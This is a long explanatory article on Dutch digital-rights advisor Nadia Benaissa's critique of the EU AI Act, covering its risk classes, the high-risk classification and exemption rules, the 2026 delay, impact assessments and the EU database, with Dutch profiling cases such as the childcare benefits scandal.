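# Nadia Benaissa on the EU AI Act's risk classes, high-risk obligations and redress

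## Who Nadia Benaissa is and how the AI Act sorts AI systems by risk

Nadia Benaissa is a legal policy advisor at Bits of Freedom, a Dutch organisation founded in 2000 that works to protect privacy and freedom of communication. Since 2021 she has commented on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. Benaissa partly accepts this approach, but she argues that it gives people too little protection against the systems that public authorities and companies use to judge them, and too few ways to challenge wrong results.

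Benaissa is a lawyer by training. In February 2022 she told a Dutch Senate committee that she worked mostly on algorithms and AI, alongside privacy law. She also said that Bits of Freedom was "absolutely not" against technology or innovation (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar gesprek*, 2022). Bits of Freedom still listed her as a policy advisor in its annual report of May 2026.

Her earliest detailed text on the Act is Bits of Freedom's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a letter dated 4 June 2021 that she signed with her colleague Lotte Houwing. They sent it to the Dutch ministries of the Interior, Justice and Economic Affairs, hoping to shape the government's reply to the Act's first draft. In June 2023 she wrote a paper for the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, which had asked Bits of Freedom for its concerns about algorithms. Later that year she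 gave an interview to CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups.

### The Dutch cases

Benaissa wrote in the 2023 paper for Bits of Freedom that colleagues elsewhere in Europe look to the Netherlands when they want an example of algorithms going wrong. The best-known example is the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithmic system to build risk profiles of applicants, to catch inaccurate and possibly fraudulent applications early. Nationality was one of the risk factors, according to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic machines*.

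The authority falsely accused parents of fraud, suspended their benefits and opened hostile investigations, and the profiling fell mainly on people of colour, people with low incomes and Muslims, Benaissa said in CIVICUS's interview *AI regulation*. Bits of Freedom, a campaigning organisation, put the number of wrongly accused families at over 26,000 in a February 2021 guest article for the European Digital Rights network (EDRi), *We want more than “symbolic” gestures in response to discriminatory algorithms*. That figure counts families the authority accused, which may differ from the number its algorithm flagged. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost jobs, marriages or homes. A parliamentary inquiry found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the Dutch government resigned.

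The victims could not easily show that the authority had made a mistake. Those who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text. Benaissa told the senators that it took years for outsiders to get enough information to understand what was going on. To contest a risk score, a person has to know that the score exists, what went into it and how it affected the decision, and she said that all three were hard to find out. She compared the result to Kafka, where you end up writing a defence that covers your whole life because nobody has told you what you are accused of.

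It is debatable whether the scandal was an AI scandal. The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, but not software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Bits of Freedom described the tax authority's algorithms as self-learning, which would put them within that definition. But it stressed in the same article that people chose the discriminatory indicators, and Benaissa repeated this in 2023, calling the use of nationality a deliberate decision. Officials also sent the repayment demands and blacked out the files, so a law about AI systems covers only part of what happened.

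Her other recurring case is the Top400, a crime prevention programme run by the municipality of Amsterdam. She told CIVICUS in an interview that it profiles minors and young people to identify the 400 most likely to commit offences. She said it disproportionately affects poorer children and children of colour because it concentrates on low-income and migrant neighbourhoods. In the 2023 paper she added that the children and their families came under extreme surveillance.

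The evidence is thinner for the Amsterdam list. Benaissa speaks of "AI tools" in connection with both cases but does not explain how the city picked the 400 names. A learning model, a fixed points system or officials going through police files could have ranked the children. The Act's definition would cover only the learning model, however hard the list was on the children. Proof is at least as difficult as in the benefits scandal, because a fifteen-year-old trying to challenge a prediction about an offence that has not happened has no equivalent of the childcare receipts a parent can in principle produce.

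Benaissa explained to the senators how such skews generally arise. Police records show where officers have looked. If officers have concentrated on certain neighbourhoods or profiled people by ethnicity, a system that learns from those records will send them back to the same places, which is, in her words, predicting the past into the future. Deleting ethnicity from the data does not fix this, since postcode or income can stand in for it. She also doubted that a human check would catch the errors, because an official with a backlog has good reason to press the "big OK button".

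In the 2023 paper she added a welfare fraud algorithm in Rotterdam and a visa algorithm at the foreign ministry. She also complained that municipalities had kept using tools resembling SyRI, a state risk-profiling system, after a court stopped SyRI for breaching the right to privacy.

### Four classes of risk

The Act classifies a system mainly by what people use it for, rather than by how it works. The law treats a statistical model that ranks films for a viewer very differently from one that ranks benefit claimants for a fraud inspector, even though the software may be nearly identical. Lawyers usually describe four classes.

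| Class | What the Act does | Example | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Bans the practice | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour, with unjustified harm to them as a result | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk | Allows the system under special duties | Assessing whether someone is entitled to a public benefit | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency risk | Requires disclosure or labelling | A deepfake video | 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for marking the output of older systems |
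| Minimal risk | Imposes almost nothing | A spam filter | No special duties |

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Annex I lists product laws, through which AI can also be high-risk, for example when it serves as a safety component in a medical device. A provider can sometimes conclude under Article 6(3) that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk. The classes overlap, so a high-risk system may also have to meet the disclosure rules.

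The benefits system would be classed as high-risk today. The Top400, if it used AI, is harder to classify. The Act bans predicting whether a person will offend when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom (2025) argued in a submission to the data protection authority that risk profiling in crime fighting falls under that ban. From 2 December 2026, the July 2026 amendment also bans AI that generates child sexual abuse material and "nudifier" apps that produce intimate images of people without their consent, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

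Duties then depend on who you are. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts it simply: providers develop AI systems and deployers use them. If a software company sells a fraud-detection system to a municipality, the company is the provider and the municipality the deployer. A tax office that has its own system built, and runs it under its own name, is both. The resident whom the system scores is neither. (In the 2021 draft the word for deployer was "user", so when Benaissa writes about the rights of users in her early texts she means municipalities, insurers and banks, and not the people they assess.)

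This division of roles comes from product safety law. A manufacturer of toys or lifts has to show that the product meets set requirements and put a CE mark on it before selling it. It may then sell the product anywhere in the EU, while national authorities check the market. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system likewise puts it through a conformity assessment, which it often does itself, and market surveillance authorities monitor the system afterwards. Angela Müller, a critic of the approach, told Democracy Technologies that AI ends up with the CE marks people know "from child car seats and hair dryers".

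The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market. The EU has used product safety as its model under that article for decades, and product safety law also requires checks before harm occurs. Benaissa told the senators that a Dutch law on its own would not be very effective and that Europe should act together. But the product safety model fits poorly when the person harmed is not a customer. Someone who buys a faulty hair dryer can take it back to the shop, while someone wrongly flagged by a benefits system never bought anything, has no dealings with the company that made the system, and may see only a letter from the municipality that looks like any other.

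### What Benaissa wants instead

The 2021 letter contains most of her position. She and Houwing agreed with the Commission that high-risk uses need extra protection and that some uses should be banned. But they did not think the draft's bans were real bans, because of their narrow wording and exceptions. For example, the draft banned manipulation only where harm was likely, which they thought placed an unrealistic burden of proof on vulnerable people. They wanted outright bans on manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public spaces. They also wanted the law to go beyond high-risk uses, because low- and medium-risk uses still carry some risk, and a use outside the high-risk definition may turn out to affect people badly. And they wanted enforceable rights. The draft required deployers to be able to interpret a system's output. Bits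 of Freedom asked that both deployers and the people affected be able to check whether the output was correct and lawful, and that authorities not use AI in decisions that affect citizens' lives where such checks were impossible.

Benaissa's standard of comparison is Dutch administrative law, under which a citizen can demand reasons for a decision, see the file and appeal. She told the Senate she worried that Europe would end up with a law that offered less than this. She also asked for a human rights test before an organisation starts using an AI system, and for a supervisor with enough money and staff.

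Benaissa's demands on profiling have broadened since the 2021 letter, which did not ask for a general end to it. In April 2024, responding to Dutch plans to revise administrative law, Benaissa and Keskindemir (2024) asked public authorities in *Consultatie algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* to stop developing and using profiling algorithms that carry a risk of discrimination. Berna Keskindemir signed for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Benaissa and Dallinga (2026) made the same call in the title of a June 2026 article, *De overheid moet stoppen met profileringsalgoritmen* ("Government must stop using profiling algorithms"). The Staatscommissie, the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism, also called in May 2026 for a halt to the government's current data-driven profiling, citing discrimination and weak legal protection.

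### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 delay

Most of these statements concern texts that have since changed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and Benaissa's letter followed within weeks. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for its position, which Context's *What does the AI Act mean for digital rights in the EU* called "tougher draft legislation". That September, as negotiations with the member states' governments were getting under way, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) set out recommendations for the talks.

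In the CIVICUS interview, which dates from this stage, Benaissa welcomed a ban on both live and after-the-fact biometric identification, mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments and a compulsory AI database. She was discussing Parliament's version, before the final negotiations, so her praise, like her criticism, applies to the text as it stood at the time. The EU formally adopted the Act in spring 2024 (Smuha and Yeung, *The European Union's AI Act*), and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties were to start in stages, with those for Annex III systems due on 2 August 2026.

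The high-risk duties due on 2 August 2026 did not start then. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package of changes that would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the supporting rules. Negotiators replaced that mechanism with fixed delays, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year.

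In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators explained that delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The technical standards that show providers how to meet the requirements in practice were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. Parliament's negotiators also had a broader aim. In *Overeenkomst bereikt* (2026), a statement by the EPP Group, Parliament's largest, Arba Kokalari said the group's top priority was more time for companies and less bureaucracy.

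I find the first reason hard to dismiss.

Without standards, providers have to guess what will count as compliance, and nobody can check their guesses in a country that lacks a working authority. But waiting leaves the people these systems assess less protected. A municipality can run a fraud-scoring system until December 2027 without the high-risk duties that would have applied from August 2026. Data protection law, equal treatment law and the Act's own bans still apply. People also keep the ordinary right to appeal a decision, but they can use it only if they can find out what to appeal against.

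## What counts as high-risk and who decides

The delay matters only for systems that count as high-risk. A system that falls just short of high-risk is exempt from nearly all of the Act's duties in both 2026 and 2028. In the June 2021 letter from Bits of Freedom, Benaissa and Lotte Houwing warned that the Commission's focus on uses it expected to be high-risk would leave some harmful systems outside the rules. They called the proposal incomplete for that reason.

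Their remedy was to add measures for systems that do not count as high-risk, but they did not say which ones. The choice matters. A municipality could easily comply with a duty to tell residents that software has assessed them, but requiring the maker of a spam filter to run a full risk management system would be a heavy burden and protect hardly anyone.

The 2024 Act did contain one modest duty of this general kind. Article 4 obliged all providers and deployers, whatever the class of their systems, to make sure their staff knew enough about AI. Since the July 2026 amendment, they have only had to take measures to support that knowledge. The European Union explained in the preamble that the stricter version burdened smaller companies in particular. The change moved the law further from what Benaissa asked for.

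### How Article 6 draws the line

AI in regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, is high-risk only if product law already requires an outside body to check the product. The systems Benaissa writes about, in benefits, policing or migration, are classed as high-risk under Annex III.

Only certain uses within Annex III's eight areas count as high-risk. The list of uses is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May to help companies and authorities apply Article 6. The essential services area, for instance, has four entries: deciding on public benefits, judging creditworthiness, assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls. Pricing car insurance is not on the list. The creditworthiness entry expressly excludes systems for detecting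 financial fraud, even though a customer whose account a bank freezes by mistake may be unable to pay the rent.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose that the provider gives it in its manuals, contracts and advertising. The European Commission writes in the same draft that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class through a line in the terms of service if its sales material promotes a high-risk use. Having a human take the final decision does not change the classification either, because the system still serves the same purpose.

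Even a use on the list can drop out again under Article 6(3). The legislators added this exemption during the negotiations, so the 2021 letter does not discuss it. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider can rely on this if one of four conditions holds:

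- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade or spotting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by tidying the language of a completed staff evaluation.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
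- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as looking up the relevant legal provisions.

On the European Commission's reading, a system that meets any one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of whether it is risky, and its provider may treat it as exempt even if some risks remain. That is odd in a law that is supposed to sort systems by risk. The Commission tries to limit the problem by reading all four conditions narrowly. For example, a tool that labels documents as more or less useful does not count as performing a narrow procedural task. Providers also cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules, because the combination counts as one system.

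A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. As in data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring decisions. The tool could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Grouping people by age or height without predicting or judging anything about them is not necessarily profiling. The rule on profiling probably matters more than the four conditions for the kind of system Benaissa criticises, since software that picks out suspicious parents or likely young offenders can hardly avoid evaluating them.

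A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a reprint of the current text, shows that the July 2026 amendment kept both the exemption and the documentation duty. When a provider uses the exemption, the high-risk duties do not apply to the deployer either, so a software company that decides its product is exempt also decides that a municipality buying it has no high-risk duties towards its residents.

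National market surveillance authorities can overrule the provider's classification. They can evaluate the system, order the provider to make it comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid them. But an authority first needs a reason to evaluate the system, and people affected by an exempted system may never learn that it exists.

### Two kinds of self-assessment

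Critics often complain about "self-assessment" under the Act, a term that covers two different decisions. The first is classification, which determines whether a system is high-risk. The second is the conformity assessment, a later check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. A provider that wrongly classifies its system as exempt never reaches the conformity assessment, so even a strict assessment would not catch the mistake.

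Providers classify their own systems in every Annex III area. They also do most of the conformity assessments themselves, through internal control, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' study *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Biometric systems are the exception, because under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk biometric system may do its own conformity assessment only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise an independent assessor, called a notified body, must do it. If the police or the migration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead of the notified body. Until those standards exist, these systems will normally need an outside check. Software that only confirms that travellers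 match their passport photos does not need one, because Annex III excludes such verification.

No such rule exists for systems that assess benefit claimants, pupils or job applicants. Their providers can do the whole conformity assessment themselves, whether or not they follow standards.

### A worked example: scoring benefit recipients for fraud

Suppose a municipality buys software that has learned from old fraud cases and gives every resident on social assistance a score. Inspectors start with the residents who score highest. Because the software learned its rules from data, it is very likely an AI system under the Act.

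Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. For new applications, the European Commission rejects the objection the municipality might make, that its software only suggests whom to check and an official decides the rest. In its draft, the Commission classifies as high-risk a system that flags applications for sickness benefit when it finds signs of fraud, after which a case handler takes over, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or refusal. It also classifies as high-risk a fraud-prediction score used to judge who is eligible for social housing or unemployment benefit.

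These examples concern applicants, whereas this municipality scores people who already receive the benefit. But the Commission also writes that an authority may evaluate eligibility after a first decision, and that the person may then have to repay money. Given this and the words "revoke" and "reclaim" in point 5(a), it is hard to see how the score could fall outside Annex III.

The software uses personal data to predict whether a particular person is cheating. This is profiling, so the supplier cannot use the exemption. Even without the rule on profiling, the supplier would struggle to qualify, because the Commission does not accept a score as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of someone's case as preparatory work.

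So the system is high-risk. The company that sells it has to recognise this, carry out the conformity assessment and declare that the system complies, without involving an outside body. The market surveillance authority may check it later. If the municipality builds the software itself, it takes on the company's role and assesses its own work. The same happens if it buys a general data analysis tool and turns it into a fraud detector, since anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider. Each EU country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a municipality that gets this wrong may face a lower fine than a company would, or none.

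A system that is already running may also have until well after December 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission, the Act applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

On the classification itself, the Commission's reading gives Benaissa what she would presumably want. Other software in the same benefits office gets different treatment in the draft:

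| Tool | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Chatbot that looks up facts, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It supplies existing information without evaluating it |
| Software that summarises medical reports for the case handler | Exempt | The case handler must still review the relevant information |
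| Software that sends an application to the right department | Outside Annex III | It does not evaluate eligibility |

Most of this seems sensible, although legal and factual questions may be hard to separate in practice. In a benefits case, for example, the whole dispute can be about whether someone lives alone, which sounds like a factual question.

The blind spots that Benaissa and Houwing predicted appear just outside point 5(a). Dutch municipalities waive local taxes for residents with very low incomes. The European Commission says that tax remission is not a benefit or service in the sense of point 5(a). A model that screened these requests for fraud would therefore fall outside the point, although many of the applicants may also be on social assistance.

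In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, EU legislators acknowledged that AI systems outside the high-risk class can also be biased. They gave another example, tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from public services. The amendment allows the providers and deployers of such systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It does not require them to do so, whereas the 2021 letter asked for obligations.

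### Why the legislators chose a closed list

The main argument for the list is that it keeps requirements proportionate to potential harm. Most AI systems do little harm, even in sensitive areas, and the European Commission writes that a limited list spares the majority of them unnecessary burdens. The exemption also spares minor tools within the listed uses. Without it, a translation program in a benefits office would need the same risk management and documentation as a system that decides who gets the benefit.

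The other main argument for a list is legal certainty. A listed use has the same classification in Portugal as in the Netherlands, and a company can look it up before it spends money on development. An open standard, under which every system that could seriously harm people is high-risk, would cover many of the systems the list misses. But in most cases the provider would have to apply that standard to its own system, so the law would rely even more on self-assessment.

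According to the preamble to the 2024 Act, existing outside certifiers have experience in product safety, but the risks here are of a different kind. The legislators therefore made self-assessment the rule outside biometrics, at least initially. Their worry about capacity looks reasonable in hindsight, since the European Union gave late national arrangements for conformity assessment as one reason for the 2026 amendment. Requiring outside checks for every Annex III system would probably have created a long queue. That is a reason to phase in such checks, but it has little bearing on whether a company should have the last word on its own benefits software in 2035.

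The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses within the eight areas without a new law. It must also delete a condition of the exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that this is needed to protect people. These powers address part of the blind-spot objection, but evidence of harm takes time to collect. In the childcare benefits scandal, outsiders took years to find out what the tax authority had been doing.

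The list may not give much certainty. FRA cites a 2023 study in which the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify more than 100 AI systems that companies use. About 18 per cent were high-risk, 42 per cent were low-risk and 40 per cent were unclear. The study predates the exemption, which removed some systems from the high-risk class but gave providers four more conditions to interpret.

The European Commission's guidelines are supposed to clear up such doubts. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means.

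### What providers make of the rules

The best evidence on how classification works in practice comes from the Fundamental Rights Agency's December 2025 study. Its researchers held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about systems in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The systems came from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews.

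They chose systems that looked high-risk to them. The people who made or used those systems often disagreed or did not know, and sometimes two people gave different answers about the same system. Some gave reasons that have no basis in Article 6. One thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because the organisation had already dealt with the risks. The provider of a tool that assesses young children's reading thought the tool performed a narrow procedural task as a small part of a larger system.

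Others doubted that the Act applied to them at all. One provider of employment software said its system was not AI because it did not use deep learning, which the Act's definition does not require. The provider admitted that the system still threatened fundamental rights. Another warned that the definition encourages companies to say they only use regression tools, a simpler statistical technique, which "can be just as problematic". A company that decides its system is not AI does not need the exemption, so nobody has to document or register that decision.

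Several interviewees thought their system was not high-risk because a human made the decision. A developer of social insurance software was less sure, and said perhaps the official "just presses the button". Benaissa had made a similar point to the Dutch senators about officials with a backlog.

FRA concluded that the exemption could substantially reduce the number of systems under the high-risk rules, and that providers might misclassify systems by mistake or to avoid their duties. It also found that none of the providers or deployers it interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. That matters for the conformity assessment too, because a provider that has never thought about the right to social security is unlikely to discover on its own that its software infringes it. FRA would keep self-assessment, but it wants a narrow reading of the exemption, close monitoring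 of how providers use it, and independent supervisors with enough money and expertise.

The study's thirty-eight interviews cannot show how often providers get the classification wrong. They also took place between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, when the high-risk rules did not yet apply and there were no guidelines on classification. Some of the confusion may have cleared up since, because the Commission's draft guidelines answer several questions that puzzled the interviewees, including the one about human decision-makers.

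FRA criticises the exemption and cites concerns about it raised by the European Parliament's own Legal Service and a group of civil society organisations in 2023, and by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter in 2024.

Two of FRA's interviewees were developing a system to take over administrative work in benefits offices, including transcribing and summarising conversations with applicants. They considered it high-risk because it would contribute to decisions. The European Commission, however, would exempt a tool that only transcribes and summarises such a conversation, provided that the case handler is present and able to check the summary. The applicant's protection then depends on whether the case handler reads the summary closely enough to notice what is missing.

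## What public authorities must assess and publish before using a high-risk system

In her 2023 CIVICUS interview, Benaissa counted mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments and an AI database among civil society's gains. Both were part of Parliament's version of the Act. The assessment requires an organisation to consider whom a system could harm before using it. The database lets outsiders find out that the system exists. Bits of Freedom belonged to a coalition of 150 organisations that lobbied the EU institutions, and Benaissa said it had helped to draft amendments.

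Benaissa noted at the time that the high-risk categories and enforcement were still in dispute. The duties to assess and publish both made it into the final law, but the assessment lost the parts that could have stopped a bad system or given the people affected a say.

| | Parliament's version, June 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must assess | All deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some banks and insurers |
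| If the deployer finds no way to reduce the risks | It may not use the system | No such rule |
| Consulting affected groups | As far as possible, with six weeks to respond (smaller companies exempt) | A suggestion in the preamble |
| Publication | Public authorities publish a summary | Public authorities publish a summary |

### What Article 27 requires

Limiting the duty to fewer deployers makes little difference to the cases Benaissa usually raises, because municipalities, tax offices and police forces all have to make the assessment under Article 27. So do private organisations that provide public services, such as schools and hospitals, and companies that use high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. If a municipality and a supermarket use the same program to sift job applications, only the municipality has to assess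 how it might affect the applicants' rights.

Before first use, the deployer has to describe:

- the work process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people whom this is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain.

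The risks of harm are the difficult part of the assessment. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and this definition still appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the current text. The definition works well for products such as lifts but is harder to apply to discrimination, where each person may suffer only a small disadvantage, such as an extra check, and the problem is that the same kind of people suffer it every time. A municipality that scores benefit recipients for fraud risk could truthfully write that any one resident is unlikely to face a wrongful investigation, and still send its inspectors mostly to the same few streets.

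The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. The deployer does not have to wait for an answer, because nobody outside the organisation has to approve the assessment. EU data protection law is stricter. If an organisation's data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before processing the data, and the authority can forbid the processing.

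Article 27 also does not require deployers to consult the people affected. The preamble to the 2024 Act mentions that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A municipality that consults none of them breaks no rule, although the parents in the childcare benefits scandal could probably have told the tax authority more about the likely harm than its own staff knew.

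Most public authorities have to publish a summary of the findings, but they don't have to publish the full assessment. Someone who wants to contest a score may learn from the summary that the municipality saw single parents as a group at risk, but not how it reached that view or why it thought its precautions were good enough.

The standard form does not seem to exist yet. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps carry out the Act, must supply a questionnaire for deployers and was still developing it in 2026. Article 27 is one of the delayed high-risk duties and applies only from 2 December 2027.

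The duty concerns first use, so it is less clear what a municipality must do about a fraud score it has been using since 2025. Presumably it has to comply by August 2030, the last deadline for older public-sector systems, but the wording leaves room to argue otherwise.

### The EU database

Before a provider sells an Annex III system, it must register the system in the EU database. The entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and the countries where it is for sale. The provider normally adds its declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A public authority that wants to use the system then registers itself, links to the provider's entry, and adds summaries of its fundamental rights assessment and of any data protection assessment. Anyone can search the database for free, except for a closed section mainly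 for police and migration systems.

If a public authority finds that a high-risk system it wants to use is not in the database, it must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. This rule has more force than most of the others because a company that doesn't register its system loses its government customers until it does.

Private deployers do not register, so a bank customer can look up a credit scoring system but cannot see which banks use it. The database also does not show people whether a system has scored them. It helps people who already suspect something, and perhaps helps journalists and campaigners most.

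The Netherlands already has a public register of government algorithms, the Algoritmeregister. According to *Principes voor profilering*, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme's May 2026 report on government profiling, the register is incomplete and depends on government organisations registering and classifying their algorithms voluntarily. The EU database will make registration compulsory, but providers will still classify their own systems.

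### The dispute over exempted systems

The 2024 Act also required providers that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption to register. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, though providers would still have had to document their reasons for relying on the exemption. The proposal has some logic, since the maker of a harmless tool arguably shouldn't have to enter it in a register of risky ones.

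At this stage, only the provider has decided that the system is harmless. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to ending registration, warning that it would make providers less accountable and tempt them to claim the exemption without good grounds. An authority can ask for a provider's reasoning only if it knows that the system exists, and the database is the obvious place to find out.

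The European Parliament and Council of the EU mostly rejected the Commission's position. In the preamble to their *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026), the Dutch text of the amendment, they called keeping exempted systems in the database crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They did shorten the list of details that providers must enter, to cut costs. Under the 2024 version, providers had to name the condition they relied on and summarise their grounds. Outsiders need that kind of information to spot a doubtful claim, so a shorter form could make such claims harder to detect.

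Public authorities have to register their use of high-risk systems only, which also leaves a gap that nobody in this dispute tried to close. A resident could find out that a company offers an exempted document tool in the Netherlands, but not whether the local benefits office has bought it.

### Is this double work?

Officials who already write data protection impact assessments may wonder what the assessment required before using a high-risk system adds. Organisations must write a data protection impact assessment when they process personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk to people, which clearly includes scoring benefit recipients for fraud. Both assessments cover the risks to the people concerned and the measures to reduce those risks. In a small municipality, the same privacy officer would probably write both, leaving less time to test whether the software works.

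The legislators tried to limit the overlap. Where a data protection assessment already covers a point, the fundamental rights assessment only has to supplement it. In similar cases, a deployer may also rely on its own earlier assessment or one by the provider. The Dutch interior ministry is developing an online tool for filling in the IAMA, a Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. The ministry wants to combine this where possible with the data protection form and the coming EU questionnaire, so that authorities do not repeat work.

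Merging the forms seems sensible. Dropping the fundamental rights assessment would be riskier, because data protection assessments have apparently not led authorities to assess those risks. They had already been compulsory for years when the Fundamental Rights Agency looked for structured assessments of fundamental rights risks and found none. That gives little reason to think that authorities will consider equal treatment or social security in a data protection assessment.

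Borrowing an assessment from the provider is more questionable than merging forms, because a software company in another country cannot know that the municipality's inspectors have been visiting one neighbourhood twice as often as the rest. Small municipalities could share the general part of an assessment, but they would have to write the local part themselves, which is most of the work.

### Safeguards or a stop

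An impact assessment assumes that the authority will probably go ahead with the system. Benaissa no longer wants government to go ahead with profiling. Her April 2024 demand covered only profiling algorithms that carry a risk of discrimination, but the title of her June 2026 article with Dallinga calls for a stop without qualification. The two demands differ in practice only if some profiling algorithms carry no such risk.

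In July, her colleague Alice Dallinga described a campaign with a similar aim. For Bits of Freedom's *Open Kaart Overheid* (2026), she invited people who had experienced digital profiling by the government to a workshop in Amsterdam, where they could turn their experiences into maps made of text, fabric or thread. Bits of Freedom wants to collect the maps in an atlas and use it to persuade the government to end discriminatory data-driven profiling.

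*Nadia Benaissa (Bits of Freedom): 'Algoritmes versterken vooroordelen'*, an interview with Prins (2026) on 3 December 2026, repeats Benaissa's warning about skewed data. This time her example was DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, which used an algorithm to choose which students to investigate for fraud. She spoke of the algorithm in the present tense, but Cursor's *State Commission*, an article from Eindhoven's technical university, describes profiling methods that DUO "once used".

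The state commission, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, has made the fullest case for a stop. Professors Sennay Ghebreab and Linnet Taylor chaired the subcommittee behind its May report, according to the University of Amsterdam article *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). The commission argued that authorities treat profiling as a technical choice when it is a choice about how the state approaches its citizens. Authorities often make that choice without an explicit democratic decision. The commission shares Benaissa's concern that people cannot see how an authority scored them, and adds that the groups most affected have little influence on the systems. Different authorities also tend to profile the same groups, so the burden adds up even if each check looks minor.

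The commission would replace profiling with random checks or checks on everybody. It still thinks government can use data to find and reduce inequality if the people concerned explicitly agree.

Random checks can lose public money by missing fraud that a risk score would find. Suppose 10,000 people receive a benefit, 200 of them commit fraud, and inspectors can investigate 500. A random draw would find about ten of the 200, while a score that did three times as well would find 30. The score would also lead inspectors to 470 people who had done nothing wrong, compared with 490 in the random draw, but the 470 would mostly resemble one another. Checking everyone avoids singling out similar people, and it can work where a computer only has to compare two records. But sending an inspector to 10,000 homes would be expensive and far more intrusive than using a random draw or a score.

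Real scores may not do three times as well as chance. The commission found that there is often no empirical evidence that profiling adds value. An authority can hardly measure that value without also checking a random sample, so even officials who trust their software have a reason to want some random checks.

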